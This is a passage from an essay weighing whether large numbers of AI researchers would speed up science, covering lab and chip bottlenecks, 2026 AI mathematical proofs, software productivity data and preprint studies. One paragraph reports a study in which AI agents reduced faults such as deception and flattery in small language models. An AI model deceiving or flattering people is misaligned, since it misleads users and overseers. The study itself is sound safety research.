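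Laboratories are a more serious limit. In the example based on Growiec and colleagues' estimates, ten times as many researchers in the same laboratories produce 2.5 times as much research, and a thousand times as many produce only 6 times as much. With no duplication and β at 3, the thousandfold increase would then make technology 1.8 times as advanced in the long run, instead of 10 times.

Besiroglu and Forethought both expect people to get around this limit. AI researchers could plan each experiment far more carefully, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Laboratories could also test a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year. Forethought adds that mathematics and theoretical computer science need few experiments, so average progress could be fast even if some fields made none. These are plausible ways to get more from a laboratory, but nobody has shown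 that they would be enough for a thousandfold increase in researchers. Patients in drug trials, for example, would still have to take a drug for months or years before doctors knew whether it worked.

Computing power has no close equivalent in the human expansion. AI researchers run on the same kinds of chips that AI experiments need, whereas a new scientist in Shanghai does not use up the microscope time of a scientist in Boston. A company that uses half of its chips to run AI researchers has only half left for their experiments. The number of AI researchers therefore depends on chip factories and power stations as well as on software. Cunningham and colleagues list both uses of chips among the possible bottlenecks, along with human labour, data and the chips needed to train new models.

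AI researchers take far less time to train than human ones. Raising and educating a scientist takes more than twenty years. Developers can train a model in months, then run as many copies as their chips allow, each with the same knowledge. They can also use what one copy learns to train later models. But people who can direct and check the work would still be scarce.

The difficulty of research problems applies to AI as much as to people. The human record is most useful on this point, because β describes the problems more than the people who work on them. That record gives good reason to expect that even a very large one-time addition of AI researchers would produce a burst of growth that fades, unless their number kept growing.

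### What AI research produced in 2026

Mathematics lacks several of the usual bottlenecks because it needs no laboratory and computers can check proofs. AI has also made its most dramatic progress there. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a computer-checkable version was ready the next day. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the two proofs that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

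These results count against the view that more research effort achieves little. Capable people had worked on both problems for decades, and AI solved them within weeks of each other. But the results come from the kind of field where optimists and sceptics agree AI should do best, and neither theorem will visibly raise productivity soon.

In software, where the later steps are slower, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). If the two figures describe the same developers, releases rose with roughly the fourth root of coding activity. At that rate, ten times as much code would bring about 80% more releases. This fits Clancy's model well, since someone still has to decide what to build, test it and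 persuade people to use it. Those steps could also become faster as companies reorganise or give more of them to AI.

Research on AI safety shows a similar contrast between tasks with a clear score and tasks that need judgement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small language models, such as deception and flattery. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents could measure each fault, so they could try many methods and keep those that worked.

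Choosing what to study gives no such quick feedback. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, and the paper estimates that human researchers would agree 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from that. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, and two scored near chance and one below it. At least by this test, models have improved much faster at solving problems than at choosing them.

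If this weakness lasts, a thousand AI researchers would still need people to select their projects, and human judgement would become the scarce input. But the test covers one field and uses expert opinion as its standard, and experts are often wrong about which research will succeed. A company with very cheap AI researchers could also try both proposals instead of choosing between them, if it had enough chips.

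Ordinary academic output had changed much less by the middle of the year. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) examined about 70,000 papers from a large preprint archive and records of nearly all the papers posted there over two decades. The number of AI papers had more than quadrupled in recent years, but other fields had sped up only slightly. Researchers who were already posting papers before 2020 were named on many more papers, but their output was nearly flat when credit for each paper was divided among its co-authors. Papers did not contain more theorems either.

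Brand also had AI models check 4,800 mathematical proofs for mistakes. The number of mistakes they found seems to have risen in 2025, though it should have fallen if authors were routinely using AI to review their work. This suggests that many mathematicians were not yet using AI even for this cheap and useful task. Brand suspects that scientists' limited attention, slow physical experiments and the high price of the best models are also part of the explanation.

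The study came out in June, before the October and November proofs, and it covers public papers rather than work inside companies. It is good evidence that AI had not yet transformed most of academic science, but weaker evidence about what AI can do. Slow adoption is the kind of bottleneck Cowen describes, but it should ease with time, unlike the difficulty of the problems.

National productivity figures cannot yet settle the question. American output per hour has grown faster lately, but CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that output has grown at about its earlier pace. Labour input has grown about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–2019. Companies may simply have shed workers they no longer needed after the pandemic.
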